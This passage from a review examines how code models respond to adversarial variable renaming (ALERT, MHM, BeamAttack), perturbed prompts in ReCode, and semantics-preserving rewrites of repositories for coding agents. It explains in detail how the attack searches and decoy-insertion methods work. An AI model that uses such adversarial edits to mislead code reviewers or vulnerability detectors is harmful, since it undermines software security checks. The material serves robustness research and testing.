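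Du and colleagues conclude that the more effective attacks tend to be slower and produce less natural code. The trade-off with speed has clear exceptions, since WIR-Random was the fastest attack and the second most effective, while ALERT used the most queries and came fourth in effectiveness. The evidence for a trade-off with naturalness is stronger. MHM and WIR-Random had the highest success rates and produced the programs least similar to the originals by automatic measures. ALERT and ACCENT, which both look for similar names, changed the code less.

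The choice between random and similar names sometimes makes little difference. WIR-Random and ACCENT each tried 30 candidates per variable and used a similar number of queries, and their success rates differed by only about two percentage points.

Automatic similarity measures can also allow names that people would find odd. BeamAttack, an attack by Du and colleagues, takes its names from CodeBERT in much the same way as ALERT. It first targets the kinds of statement where renaming had worked best, such as `for` loops in clone detection. BeamAttack succeeded more often than ALERT in all 18 comparisons. But in one successful example it renamed `param` to `ram`, `bar` to `ban` and `foundit` to `foundait`. The new names resemble the originals mostly in spelling, and a reviewer would probably question all three.

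The success rates for summaries need the most caution. They averaged 52% across the five attacks, compared with 24% for clone detection and 23% for vulnerability detection. Du and colleagues count an attack as successful if the new summary gets a BLEU score of 0 against the reference. The models' summaries averaged only 15 to 19 out of 100 before any attack, so many already had little overlap with the reference. A function's name is also a legitimate clue to what the function does. When Du and colleagues let MHM change one identifier in a function's name or parameters, it succeeded on 61% of CodeBERT's summaries.

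For clone detection, names matter far more than structure. MHM succeeded against CodeBERT on 47.13% of the pairs. StyleTransfer succeeded on only 0.42%, even though it could try 500 altered versions with reordered statements, different loops or added code that never runs.

Wen and colleagues defend such searches as stress tests. Organisations have different naming conventions, so a model that works well with only some conventions is less useful, even if nobody is attacking it. In one of their examples, the model must identify which of 250 programming exercises a Java program solves. Renaming the variable `count` to `nil` made it choose the wrong exercise.

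Success rates from such tests are hard to compare when the searches try different numbers of names. Wen and colleagues changed ALERT to rank names by the similarity of the whole program rather than the name alone, and its success rate against CodeBERT on the exercise task rose from 60.47% to 70.21%. The new method also kept 90 candidates per variable instead of 30, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

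### Whether large models have the same weakness

All the models attacked so far are small by current standards and date from 2020 or 2021. In *SoK*, a December 2025 review of the security of AI for code, Wu, Li and colleagues also tested six larger models: GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Llama 4 Scout. Newer models have since replaced these, and the tests used fixed edits rather than a search for the worst variable name.

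The clearest improvement is in translating programs between Java and Python. Wu and colleagues altered the loops, conditions, expressions or order of the original code and ran the translations. They measured the relative drop in the share that worked:

$$\text{drop} = 1 - \frac{\text{pass rate after the edit}}{\text{pass rate before}}$$

Five of the models had drops of between 6% and 13% in both directions. Qwen3 had a drop of 38% from Python to Java, which Wu and colleagues attribute mainly to answers in the wrong format for the tests. The older models they compare had larger drops on average. However, these edits change the structure of the code rather than its names, so they can't show whether large models have overcome attacks like ALERT.

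A second translation test, between Java and C#, does include an attack on identifiers. The attack lowered the older models' average BLEU score from 78.96 to 70.98, a relative drop of 10%. The large models' scores fell by between 10% and 29%, and Wu and colleagues conclude that these models remain vulnerable to changes to identifiers.

That conclusion may not hold, because a correct translation that keeps the new name loses BLEU points whenever the reference uses the old one. Wu and colleagues themselves found that the large models looked more robust when they used CodeBLEU or a character-by-character comparison instead. Running the translated code to check whether it works correctly would settle the question.

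Vulnerability detection gives better evidence that names still matter, because each answer is either right or wrong. Wu and colleagues renamed functions to suggest that they were safe or vulnerable, and this reduced accuracy across the large models. Changing variable names to security-related terms mostly failed to reduce it. The weakness therefore concerns function names more than the variable names that ALERT changes, but it is still serious because a single fixed edit exposed it, without any search.

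The large models weren't generally more robust at this task either. Across all the edits, including some that added misleading code, GPT-4o's accuracy fell least, by an average of 4.4% in relative terms. UniXcoder, an older and much smaller model, came second with 6.1%, and the other five models lost between 13% and 19%. The comparison is uneven because UniXcoder was fine-tuned on functions from the same dataset, while the large models had only a prompt. GPT-4o's average also understates how much the edits affected it, because gains on some edits offset losses on others.

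### Whether rare names are to blame

These attacks show that code models rely on names, but not that the models fail because the new names were rare in the training data. ALERT's design gives some reason to doubt that explanation. Its candidates come from CodeBERT's own predictions, so most of them should be names, or parts of names, that appeared often in similar code in CodeBERT's training data. ALERT can still produce rare names by combining common fragments, but `queue` is a common word in programs, so a name evidently doesn't have to be rare to change the answer.

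Du and colleagues suggest that MHM is more successful because its unnatural names produce code unlike anything in the training data, which models handle badly. That would support the rarity explanation, but they didn't test it, and a name that is strange in one place may be common elsewhere. `qmp_async_cmd_handler` looks like a name from QEMU, whose control protocol is called QMP. QEMU is one of the two projects that supplied the functions for fine-tuning, so the model may have seen the name before, just not as the name of a buffer.

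Wen and colleagues also ran the searches with random strings of characters, which almost never occur in real code. This allows a more direct check of whether rarity causes the errors. If it does, random strings should cause more errors than natural names. The table gives the average success rates for CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5.

| Task | Greedy, natural names | Greedy, random strings | Genetic, natural names | Genetic, random strings |
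|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship attribution | 52.07% | 50.61% | 59.65% | 63.59% |
| Clone detection | 15.16% | 3.72% | 16.82% | 5.64% |
| Recognising the exercise | 52.15% | 58.98% | 55.99% | 72.54% |
| Vulnerability detection | 61.19% | 69.41% | 64.66% | 71.12% |

Random strings do more harm than natural names in two of the tasks, as the rarity explanation predicts. The greedy search also needed about a quarter as many queries on average with random strings, so each attempt may have been more damaging. But on clone detection, random strings succeed much less often. Perhaps the model relies on the rest of the code when a name is meaningless, whereas a natural name can mislead it about what the method does.

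Even where random strings do more harm, their rarity may not be the reason, because replacing `count` with `xqzv` also removes the information that the variable holds a count.

Wu and colleagues' tests with function names also indicate that names mislead models through their meaning rather than their rarity. Names that suggested the wrong answer usually pushed the models towards it, whether the code was safe or vulnerable. If the models were only confused by unfamiliar names, we would not expect their errors to match what the names suggested.

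Training data could still be responsible in another way. The vulnerability models learned from about 22,000 functions in only two projects. If a name appears mostly in faulty functions there, a model may treat it as a sign of a fault. This could happen even with a very common name if it occurs in too few different settings. More varied fine-tuning data should weaken these accidental links, but an attack on a finished model can't show whether they caused its errors.

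Du and colleagues' explanation for StyleTransfer's failure on clone detection fits this idea. They suggest that the training pairs already include clones with reordered or added statements, so the models learned to ignore such changes. This conjecture doesn't explain why the same models remained sensitive to renaming, since clones written by different people usually have different variable names as well.

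CodeBERT's pre-training data is public, so researchers could test the role of rarity by counting how often the data contains the names that changed an answer and the names that didn't. Comparing synonyms would be more convincing. `count` and `tally` mean nearly the same thing, but `tally` is much rarer in code. If `tally` caused more errors than equally good but common alternatives such as `total`, its rarity would be the likely reason.

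## Code generation and coding agents under reworded prompts and rewritten code

Searches such as ALERT find variable names that make a model fail, but developers don't choose names for that purpose. Tests that apply fixed perturbations come closer to showing how ordinary edits affect a model's performance.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ReCode*, ran such tests on models that write code. They left out searches guided by the model's answers because these take more computation and make it hard to keep the altered prompts natural. Their test uses HumanEval and MBPP, a set of 974 short Python problems. Each prompt contains a function's first line and its docstring, a description in plain English. ReCode alters four parts of the prompt:

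| What changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Description | "at least" | "ar leasy" |
| Description | "in a string" | "in a chain" |
| Function name | `find_char_long` | `findCharLong` |
| Syntax | a `for` loop | an equivalent `while` loop |
| Syntax | variable `s` | variable `lines` |
| Format | spaces at the start of a line | tabs |

For changes to syntax and format, the prompt also includes the first half of the reference solution, and the model writes the rest. Wang and colleagues report more than 30 kinds of change, but their tables list 28.

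Five programmers rated a sample of prompts for naturalness on a scale from 0 to 1. The originals averaged 0.92, and the altered prompts averaged 0.75 for HumanEval and 0.80 for MBPP. In a separate check, most raters agreed that the meaning was exactly the same in 90% of cases. In the other cases, the altered prompt may describe a different task, so a different answer may be reasonable.

### Drops, losses and gains

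The main tests use a temperature of 0, so the same prompt gives the same answer. Some changes, such as typos, involve chance, and for these ReCode makes five altered versions of each prompt. It then reports three measures:

- The worst-case pass rate, $R$, is the share of problems that the model solves in every altered version.
- The relative drop compares this with the original pass rate, $P$:

$$\text{drop} = \frac{P - R}{P}$$

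- The share of flipped results counts changes in both directions. A problem is lost if the model solved the original but fails on at least one altered version. It is gained if the model failed on the original but solves at least one altered version. With $N$ problems in total,

$$\text{flipped} = \frac{\text{lost} + \text{gained}}{N}$$

CodeGen-16B-mono, a model with 16 billion parameters, solves 50 of HumanEval's 164 problems (30.5%). After back-translation, which translates the description into German and back into English, it solves 40 (24.4%), a relative drop of 20%. But the result changed on 18 problems (10.98%). Since the net loss was 10, the model must have stopped solving 14 problems and started solving 4 others. It therefore failed on 28% of the problems it had solved before, more than the 20% net drop suggests.

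The same arithmetic works for other changes that have only one altered version:

| Change | Problems solved | Relative drop | Flipped | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | | | | |
| Back-translation | 40 | 20% | 10.98% | 14 | 4 |
| Description in the past tense | 50 | 0% | 7.32% | 6 | 6 |
| Description in the future tense | 51 | −2% | 6.71% | 5 | 6 |
| Function name in the other style | 48 | 4% | 3.66% | 4 | 2 |

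The past tense changed the result on 12 problems, although the pass rate alone would make it look harmless. If a model can only just solve a problem, almost any edit might change the result in either direction, so the gains don't mean that the past tense is clearer.

These numbers are small, so the 20% drop is a rough estimate. If losses and gains were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would still occur about 3% of the time. On the larger MBPP, back-translation lowered the same model's pass rate by only 4.8%, with about 40 losses and 21 gains.

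A model that solves a problem can fail when the description is made clearer. One MBPP problem is to check whether all the numbers "are different from each other are not", where "are not" is probably a slip for "or not". Back-translation turned this into "see if all numbers differ from each other". InCoder-6B, another model from 2022, solved the problem with the original wording. With the clearer wording, it wrote `!=` instead of `==`, so its function returned the opposite of the right answer.

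The share of flipped results can make weak models look stable, because a model that solves few problems has few correct results to lose. Across all description changes, GPT-J-6B has the lowest share of flipped results, at 10.98%, but it solves only 20 problems with the original descriptions and only 6 in every altered version, a drop of 70%. This also helps explain why larger CodeGen models flip more results while still solving more problems in the worst case.

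### Why some drops are so large

ReCode's changes to descriptions together cut CodeGen-16B-mono's score from 50 problems to 21, a drop of 58%. A problem counts towards the 21 only if the model solves it under all ten kinds of change. Seven of these involve chance and have five versions each, so the model has to be right 38 times. If each version had an independent 2% chance of making a correct answer wrong, the score would drop by 54%. A developer writes only one description, so ReCode's combined figures represent a bad case, even though nobody searched for changes that would make the model fail.

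Wang and colleagues conclude that models are most sensitive to changes in syntax. When the prompt includes half of the solution, these changes reduce the number of problems CodeGen-16B-mono solves from 90 to 26. However, inserting dead code, which never runs, accounts for the whole drop on its own. Rewriting loops lowers the score by only 2%, and swapping the two sides of an operation lowers it by 7%.

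In one example, the dead code is a loop that runs zero times and contains the line `return ret`. The loop comes right before the point where the model has to continue, and the model adds only an empty line, perhaps because the function looks finished. This is a real failure, but few developers would leave such a loop in their code. A more ordinary edit can also cause errors. When ReCode added an empty line at the end of another prompt, the same model left out the `else` branch it had written for the original prompt.

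ReCode also renames the most frequent variable in three ways, which helps test whether rare names cause errors. The new name is either CodeBERT's best suggestion, the name `VAR_0`, or a random string of letters and digits. The table shows the relative drop on HumanEval for five of the nine models.

| Model | CodeBERT's suggestion | `VAR_0` | Random string |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2B-mono | −3.0% | 1.5% | 9.1% |
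| CodeGen-6B-mono | 8.2% | 7.1% | 18.8% |
| CodeGen-16B-mono | 5.6% | 10.0% | 14.4% |
| InCoder-6B | 11.3% | 13.2% | 52.8% |
| GPT-J-6B | 4.9% | 12.2% | 29.3% |

Random strings caused a larger drop than names like `VAR_0` in all nine models. Neither kind of name indicates what the variable holds, so lost meaning can't easily explain the difference, but we would expect it if unfamiliar names cause errors.

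But the comparison isn't fair, because the model had to succeed with five random strings and only one `VAR_0`. Five independent risks of 13.2% would combine to about 51%, which is close to InCoder-6B's drop with random strings. The five results are probably correlated, since some problems are more fragile than others, so the extra versions may explain only part of the difference. Testing one random string per problem would be a much better comparison.

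### ReCode's claim about training data

Wang and colleagues suggest that a diverse training corpus makes models more robust. Among the models they tested with about 6 billion parameters, CodeGen solved the most problems under the altered prompts, and they think this may be because its corpus was more diverse than those of InCoder and GPT-J. They didn't test this by training models on different corpora, and the three models also differ in other ways.

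CodeGen also solved more of the original problems, so its higher score after the changes doesn't show that it is more stable. Changing the descriptions cut CodeGen-6B-mono's pass rate on HumanEval by 60% and InCoder-6B's by 56%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that CodeGen does worse on the relative measures and suggest it may rely on misleading patterns in its data.

Comparing two versions of CodeGen gives another reason to doubt that more varied training data makes code models more robust. The "multi" version was trained on several programming languages, and the "mono" version was then trained further on Python only. At 16 billion parameters, mono had the smaller relative drop in seven of eight comparisons across the four groups of changes and two benchmarks. All the problems are in Python, so training on the language being tested may matter more than variety. But mono also had more training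 overall, which could explain its advantage. Wang and colleagues also suggest adding altered prompts to the training data, which CodeFort later tried.

### Step-by-step reasoning

The models in ReCode write code directly, whereas chain-of-thought prompting has a model write out its reasoning first. This could make the model more robust, because working through the task may correct a misreading, or less robust, because a longer answer has more points at which a small change in the prompt can alter what the model writes.

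Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility*, compared six models with and without reasoning. They altered characters, words or sentences in problem descriptions from BigCodeBench and MHPP, a set of hard Python problems. Reasoning didn't consistently improve robustness or scores on the original descriptions, and its effect depended on the model, the task and how explicit the prompt was. Answers with reasoning were more robust to structural changes but fragile under low-level noise, such as odd spelling or capitalization.

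Liu and colleagues also asked whether a model's early uncertainty can warn of a wrong answer. One of their measures is entropy, which is high when several next tokens have similar probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, it is only 0.06.

Early uncertainty predicted failure with an AUROC of about 0.55 to 0.60, meaning that a randomly chosen failed answer had a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one about 55% to 60% of the time. Chance is 50%, so the signal is too weak to decide which programs to reject. Liu and colleagues find it more useful for locating where the reasoning starts to go wrong, such as the point where the model moves from reasoning to code. After a change in the prompt, the reasoning often became longer, branched into alternatives or became too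 simple, and these patterns correlated with failure. This doesn't show that the patterns caused the failures, since harder problems might produce both.

A change in a model's reasoning doesn't necessarily make it worse. In one example, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct has to put tasks in order, given when each one arrives and how long it takes. If several are waiting, the shortest goes first. With the original prompt, the model sorts all the tasks by length and ignores when they arrive. So if a five-minute task arrives at minute 0 and a two-minute task at minute 1, it wrongly puts the two-minute task first.

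When the description has irregular capital letters, the model instead writes a program that tracks the current time and considers only tasks that have arrived. This is a better plan, but the program as printed never removes finished tasks from the list, so it runs forever. The altered prompt clearly changed the approach, but neither program works. Counting changed approaches would therefore overstate the damage, as would counting flipped results, because some of those change from wrong to right.

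These results may not apply to models that developers have specially trained to reason, because here the reasoning came from the prompt.

### Coding agents on rewritten repositories

A coding agent can run its code and correct mistakes, so small changes might affect it less. In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this by rewriting whole repositories without changing what the programs do. The agents then had to fix reported bugs or add requested behaviour. An attempt succeeded if it made the relevant failing tests pass without breaking tests that already passed.

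The study used 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks built from real software projects. It combined two scaffolds, programs that run a model in a loop and give it tools, with four models: Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The mini-SWE agent scaffold uses a single agent with only a command line and keeps the full history. OpenCode has separate tools for jobs such as searching and editing, and can pass work to subagents with their own contexts.

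Mahmud and colleagues wrote a program that creates rewritten versions of each repository at random:

1. It picks three of 14 kinds of change, such as swapping the branches of an `if` statement, splitting a string in two or renaming local variables.
2. For each kind, it draws a probability between 0 and 1 and includes each source file with that probability. It always includes the files that the reference solution edits, so the agent is likely to encounter the changes.
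3. In each included file, it rewrites 70% of the places where the change is possible.

Two kinds of change add decoys, which are unused strings or methods containing words from the task description, so an agent that searches for those words also finds the decoys. The program limits how many it adds because agents that found too many often noticed the tampering and restored the original code. The program never changes the test files. The rewriting targeted a median of 6.9% of the lines for SWE-bench Verified and 7.7% for SWE-bench Pro.

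Mahmud and colleagues tested whether the changes were safe by applying each kind of change separately throughout three projects with a total of 42,971 tests. Every test gave the same result as before. This is strong evidence that the changes rarely break anything, though it doesn't prove that the programs are equivalent.

An agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next even if the code stays the same. Each combination of model and scaffold therefore attempted every original task 20 times and each of 20 rewritten versions once. The study explains why one run per version is the best use of a fixed budget. Suppose there are $R$ runs in total and $K$ runs per version. The variance of the estimated success rate is

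$$\text{Var} = \frac{K\sigma^2 + \nu}{R}$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures how much the chance of success differs between versions and $\nu$ measures the randomness of repeated runs on the same version. For example, let $\sigma^2 = 0.03$, $\nu = 0.13$ and $R = 20$. With one run on each of 20 versions, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.16/20}$, or 8.9 percentage points. With four runs on each of five versions, it is $\sqrt{0.25/20}$, or 11.2 points. A run on a new version provides information about both kinds of randomness, while a repeated run provides information about only one.

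### Small average drops and unstable rankings

The rewriting lowered success rates by only a few points on average:

| Benchmark | Scaffold | Success on original code | Average drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | mini-SWE agent | 89.05% | 1.34 |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenCode | 81.20% | 1.88 |
| SWE-bench Pro | mini-SWE agent | 76.35% | 1.88 |
| SWE-bench Pro | OpenCode | 79.33% | 3.65 |

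Success fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and the drop was statistically significant in six. If the rewriting had no effect, we would expect about one significant result in 16, so it probably did reduce success. However, Opus 4.5 had already solved these tasks, so the results only cover tasks that a strong model can do.

The largest drop was 6.7 points, for Opus 4.5 with mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Pro. Three of the 26 tasks account for about two-thirds of it, including one where the success rate fell by 50 points. A different selection of tasks could therefore give a quite different average drop. The confidence intervals cover only variation between runs on the chosen tasks, so they don't reflect the uncertainty from task selection.

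The models' robustness ranking changed with the scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost 0.2 points with mini-SWE agent, the smallest drop of the four models, but 5.5 points with OpenCode, the largest. MiniMax lost 2.7 points with mini-SWE agent and only 0.5 with OpenCode. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on the model, the scaffold and the tasks together.

Some of this reordering may be noise. With 20 runs on each version of 28 tasks, the standard error of one average drop could be as large as about 2 points. Qwen's change is large enough to be fairly convincing, but a difference of one or two points between models is weak evidence of which is more robust. The order by overall success was much steadier, staying the same in three of the four combinations of scaffold and benchmark.

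Mahmud and colleagues note that the simpler mini-SWE agent loses less on average, but its advantage on SWE-bench Verified is only about half a point, and Opus 4.5 is an exception on SWE-bench Pro. They ran no experiment to isolate why the scaffold matters. The scaffolds differ in their tools, their use of subagents and the amount of history the model sees, and any of these could be responsible. Switching a single feature on and off in one scaffold would help separate their effects.

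The transcripts show several ways rewritten code can cause trouble. When Opus 4.5 searched one project for a word from the task description, decoys misled it. In another project, Kimi blamed a failing test on a string that the rewriting had split, then submitted its incorrect fix without investigating further. MiniMax noticed in a project's history that the latest commit had added strange code, and it restored the old version before finishing. Because some agents undid the rewriting, the measured drops may understate its effect.

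On SWE-bench Verified, agents' successful runs also cost 4.0% to 22.9% more when the code had been rewritten, depending on the model and scaffold. Part of the increase probably comes from reading longer files, because many of the changes insert code, so it isn't clear how much reflects extra difficulty in understanding the program.

These results provide little evidence on whether names that are rare in training data cause failures. Renaming is only one of the 14 kinds of change, and a rewritten version has a 3/14 (21%) chance of including it. The study doesn't report its effect separately. Training data could also matter because the original code is public. If a model has memorized parts of a repository or its fix, rewriting may remove some of that advantage. Comparing the drop on old projects with the drop on code written after the model was trained would help test this.

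### What an average adds to a search

A search for names that make a model fail starts from a correct answer and stops when it finds a wrong one, so it can't find changes that improve the model's results. ReCode and the agent study both found such improvements. MiniMax with OpenCode had a success rate 55 percentage points higher on the rewritten versions of one task than on the original. Unless we count improvements as well as failures, we can't tell whether a change makes a model worse overall or mainly makes its answers vary.

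Random changes also allow an estimate of how often harm occurs, which an attack success rate can't provide. When ReCode renamed the most frequent variable to `VAR_0`, CodeGen-16B-mono failed 10 of the 90 problems it had previously solved and solved one it had previously failed. This particular renaming therefore had an 11% chance of losing a correct answer.

Such an estimate applies to everyday programming only if each change is as common in the test as in real work. ReCode and the agent study take their changes from lists and don't measure how often developers make each one. Sampling from recorded edits by programmers would give a more useful average. A search would still help find rare failures that 20 random versions might miss.

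## Whether models follow variable names or program behaviour

Tests with random edits can estimate how often a model fails, but they don't show what in the code it was relying on. Renaming tests come closer. The experimenter keeps a program's behaviour the same, makes its names meaningless or misleading, and checks what the model still gets right. For example, these three functions all compute a mean:

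```python
def average_price(prices): return sum(prices) / len(prices)
def f(a): return sum(a) / len(a)
def highest_score(scores): return sum(scores) / len(scores)
```

Each returns 5.0 for the list `[2, 4, 9]`, so a model that works out the output from the code should give the same answer for all three, and any other answer is an error. But only the first function shows that the numbers are prices, and even an expert couldn't work that out from the second. If a model describes a function's purpose less well after renaming, the cause may therefore be lost information rather than a weakness in the model.

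*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2022) gives an early example of a model that relied on names to identify a function's purpose. The model correctly suggested the name "sort" for a function, but suggested an irrelevant name when the variable `arr` was renamed `f`.

### Describing a program without its names

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, tested four large models on both kinds of task. They used Python classes from ClassEval, which have descriptive names, and programming-contest solutions from LiveCodeBench. The typical variable name has about eight characters in ClassEval and two in LiveCodeBench.

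The models first summarised the code with its original names and then with obscured ones. GPT-4o graded the summaries against reference descriptions. The table gives the scores out of 100 for whole classes in ClassEval and single functions in LiveCodeBench.

| Model | ClassEval, original | ClassEval, renamed | LiveCodeBench, original | LiveCodeBench, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 58.7 | 73.4 | 70.1 |
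| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 | 72.1 | 87.7 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 66.4 | 77.5 | 78.2 |

Scores fell by 11 to 29 points on ClassEval but by less than 6 on LiveCodeBench. In one ClassEval example, GPT-4o recognised a class as a Minesweeper game before the renaming, but afterwards it described the grid updates line by line and never mentioned the game. Some programmers would still have recognised Minesweeper from the way the code counts neighbouring cells, so lost information may not fully explain this failure. GPT-4o graded its own summaries, which makes its scores less reliable than the others.

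The LiveCodeBench results show that models can often identify an algorithm from its structure. The models described one function as turning a string into a palindrome whether or not its variables had been renamed. *Assessing Code Understanding in LLMs* (2025) also reports that models quickly recognised even lesser-known algorithms when their function names were hidden. But a model may recognise a published algorithm because it has seen many copies of it, so these results don't show that it could understand an unfamiliar one equally well.

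### Predicting output after four kinds of renaming

To test output prediction, Le and colleagues selected programs with many branches, 37 from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench. They ran each model five times on each program and tried four kinds of new names. The table shows the average drop in accuracy across the four models, in percentage points.

| New names | Example | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
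|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered placeholders | `var1` | 3.7 | 7.0 |
| Similar-looking characters | `l1Il1` | 9.3 | 14.1 |
| Terms from unrelated fields | `adrenaline_fd` | 1.8 | 9.4 |
| Names that suggest the wrong behaviour | `compute_max` for a sum | 4.0 | 3.2 |

Llama 4 Maverick had the largest single drop, from 80.2% to 56.4% on LiveCodeBench when the renaming used similar-looking characters. Only 6 of the 16 combinations of model and renaming had double-digit drops on LiveCodeBench, and none of those were DeepSeek V3's, although Le and colleagues write that nearly all models had drops that large. The ClassEval results are less certain because the sample is so small. DeepSeek V3's drop from 90.0% to 69.3% there is equivalent to about eight programs.

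Similar-looking names did the most harm on both benchmarks, and misleading names did the least on LiveCodeBench. If models relied mainly on the meaning of names, misleading names should have done the most harm. Much of the drop from similar-looking names may come from models confusing two variables, such as `l1Il1` and `l1I1l`, rather than from losing a clue to what the program does. Numbered placeholders also remove that clue but are easier to tell apart, and they caused smaller drops.

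How much a model depends on names also varies with the task. In *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned* (2023), GraphCodeBERT had to fill in a hidden operator in an `if` statement whose branches had been swapped. Consistent renaming lowered its performance by no more than about 4%. Yet ALERT, the attack that searches for natural variable names, often fooled GraphCodeBERT on other tasks.

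### Names as cues to memorised answers

Le and colleagues suggest that familiar names help a model recall a published program and its answer. If so, part of a model's score on an execution benchmark comes from memory, and renaming removes that advantage.

To test this, they gave the programs new inputs whose correct outputs differed from the published ones. They left out programs with only a few possible outputs, such as true or false, because a model could easily give the old answer by chance. With the original names, GPT-4o gave the old output for 13 LiveCodeBench programs. This fell to 5 with similar-looking characters and 2 with misleading names. For Llama 4 Maverick, the counts were 9, 5 and 3. The test is good evidence that names can trigger memorised answers, because miscalculations that happened to produce the old output wouldn't easily explain why the matches became rarer after renaming.

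But memorisation doesn't explain the size of the drops well. Misleading names removed almost all of GPT-4o's recalled answers, yet its accuracy on the original inputs fell only from 82.9% to 82.3%. Similar-looking characters left more recalled answers but lowered its accuracy by 14 points. DeepSeek V3 gave no old outputs on LiveCodeBench, and its accuracy still fell by 7.5 points with similar-looking characters.

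### New inputs, names and instructions in CruxEval

In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) tested 14 models on CruxEval, a benchmark in which models predict the output of short Python functions. In separate tests, they changed the inputs, the names or the structure of the code. The structural changes included swapping one kind of loop for another and inserting code that never runs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the three proprietary models.

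| Test | GPT-5 Nano | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark | 97.20 | 99.24 | 99.24 |
| New names | 93.88 | 75.75 | 98.37 |
| New structure | 87.92 | 76.40 | 95.79 |
| New inputs | 96.61 | 79.61 | 99.36 |
| Original inputs, extra instructions | 97.08 | 76.17 | 99.42 |

The last two rows cover only the 684 programs for which ten new inputs were available. The models' original scores on these programs were within half a point of those in the top row.

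Renaming lowered accuracy by an average of 4.3 points across the 14 models, but by only 2.8 points without GPT-5.2, which was an outlier. The 11 open models, with up to 14 billion parameters, started with much lower accuracy and changed less. For example, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 66.1% to 61.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's drop was too small to distinguish from chance.

GPT-5.2 surprisingly did worse than GPT-5 Nano, a smaller and older model. Spiess and colleagues suggest that Nano may be a compressed version of GPT-5, and that compression can make a model fit its training examples less closely. They didn't test this explanation.

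GPT-5.2's original score may be the anomaly. Three quite different changes to the code or inputs lowered its accuracy to between 75% and 80%, and so did adding instructions about types and errors without changing the programs or inputs. GPT-5.2 may have memorised answers to the public benchmark and recalled them only when the prompt had its exact original wording. Alternatively, the amount of reasoning it did before answering may have differed between runs, because Spiess and colleagues used the default API settings. They didn't test either explanation, so the 23-point drop isn't reliable evidence that GPT-5.2 depends on variable names.

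Memory can't explain all of GPT-5.2's correct answers, though. GPT-5.2 got every output right for 56% of the programs, compared with 97% for Gemini 3 Pro. If its errors on new inputs were spread evenly, it would get all ten right for only about 10% of programs ($0.796^{10}$). So the errors must be concentrated in certain programs, and for many others GPT-5.2 can evidently work out outputs it hasn't seen.

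The other prompting tests used inputs that make a program stop with an error. With the benchmark's original instructions, GPT-5.2 identified the right error in 14.8% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 48.6%. When Spiess and colleagues added an example and told the models to report errors, these scores rose to 80.6% and 98.2%. The original instructions asked for an output value and didn't mention errors, so the low scores probably reflect how literally the models followed them more than how well they understood the code.

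Telling the models to keep track of types, such as whether a value is a number or text, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score to 81.9% but GPT-5.2's only to 15.6%. Combining both instructions worked best for every model on inputs that cause errors. On ordinary inputs, however, the combination lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 81.4% to 76.0%, partly because the model now predicted errors that didn't occur.

### People and models on the same code

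People may also lose track of a program when its names are removed. For *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) asked 50 computer science undergraduates to predict the outputs of short Python and JavaScript functions without running them. For *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) later gave the same 20 functions to seven models.

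Each function had five versions. One kept the original variable names, one had uninformative names and one had misleading names. The fourth had rearranged control flow, which makes the order of execution harder to follow, and the fifth combined this with uninformative names. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the students and the two strongest models.

| Version | Students | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SmolLM3-3B |
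|---|---|---|---|
| Original variable names | 40.46 | 63.8 | 45.0 |
| Uninformative names | 38.68 | 64.2 | 44.0 |
| Misleading names | 38.02 | 51.8 | 34.2 |
| Rearranged control flow | 34.15 | 57.0 | 37.6 |
| Both changes | 31.09 | 56.2 | 33.0 |

Misleading names lowered the two models' accuracy by 12 and 11 points, but the students' by only 2.4. The students' figure is imprecise because they made only 131 attempts on the original version and 121 on the misleading one. Even if all attempts were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from a 15-point drop to a 10-point gain, so the study can't show whether people are less affected than the models. The students did take about a minute longer on average with the altered versions, so changing the code made the task harder for them in at least one way.

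The results also differ by language. In JavaScript, the students' accuracy fell from 43% to 21% with uninformative names and 26% with misleading ones. In Python, it rose from 38% to 53% with uninformative names and 50% with misleading ones. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original Python names may have encouraged hasty guesses, and that removing them made the students follow the code more carefully. But each percentage comes from only 47 to 67 attempts, and the Python increase with uninformative names could be due to chance.

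The misleading names also reduced the models' scores mostly in JavaScript. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell from 58% to 38% there, but only from 70% to 65% in Python. Each language had only ten functions, so a few unusual ones could produce this difference. The misleading version also gave each function a misleading name, while the other versions used a neutral one such as `myFunct`, so some of the harm may come from the function's name rather than its variables.

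Students with more than a year's experience did better with misleading names (56%) than with the original ones (40%), and no model clearly showed a similar improvement. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen suggest that these students rely less on names and more on structure. The percentages seem to correspond to 15 correct answers out of 27 and 17 out of 42, too few to support that conclusion.

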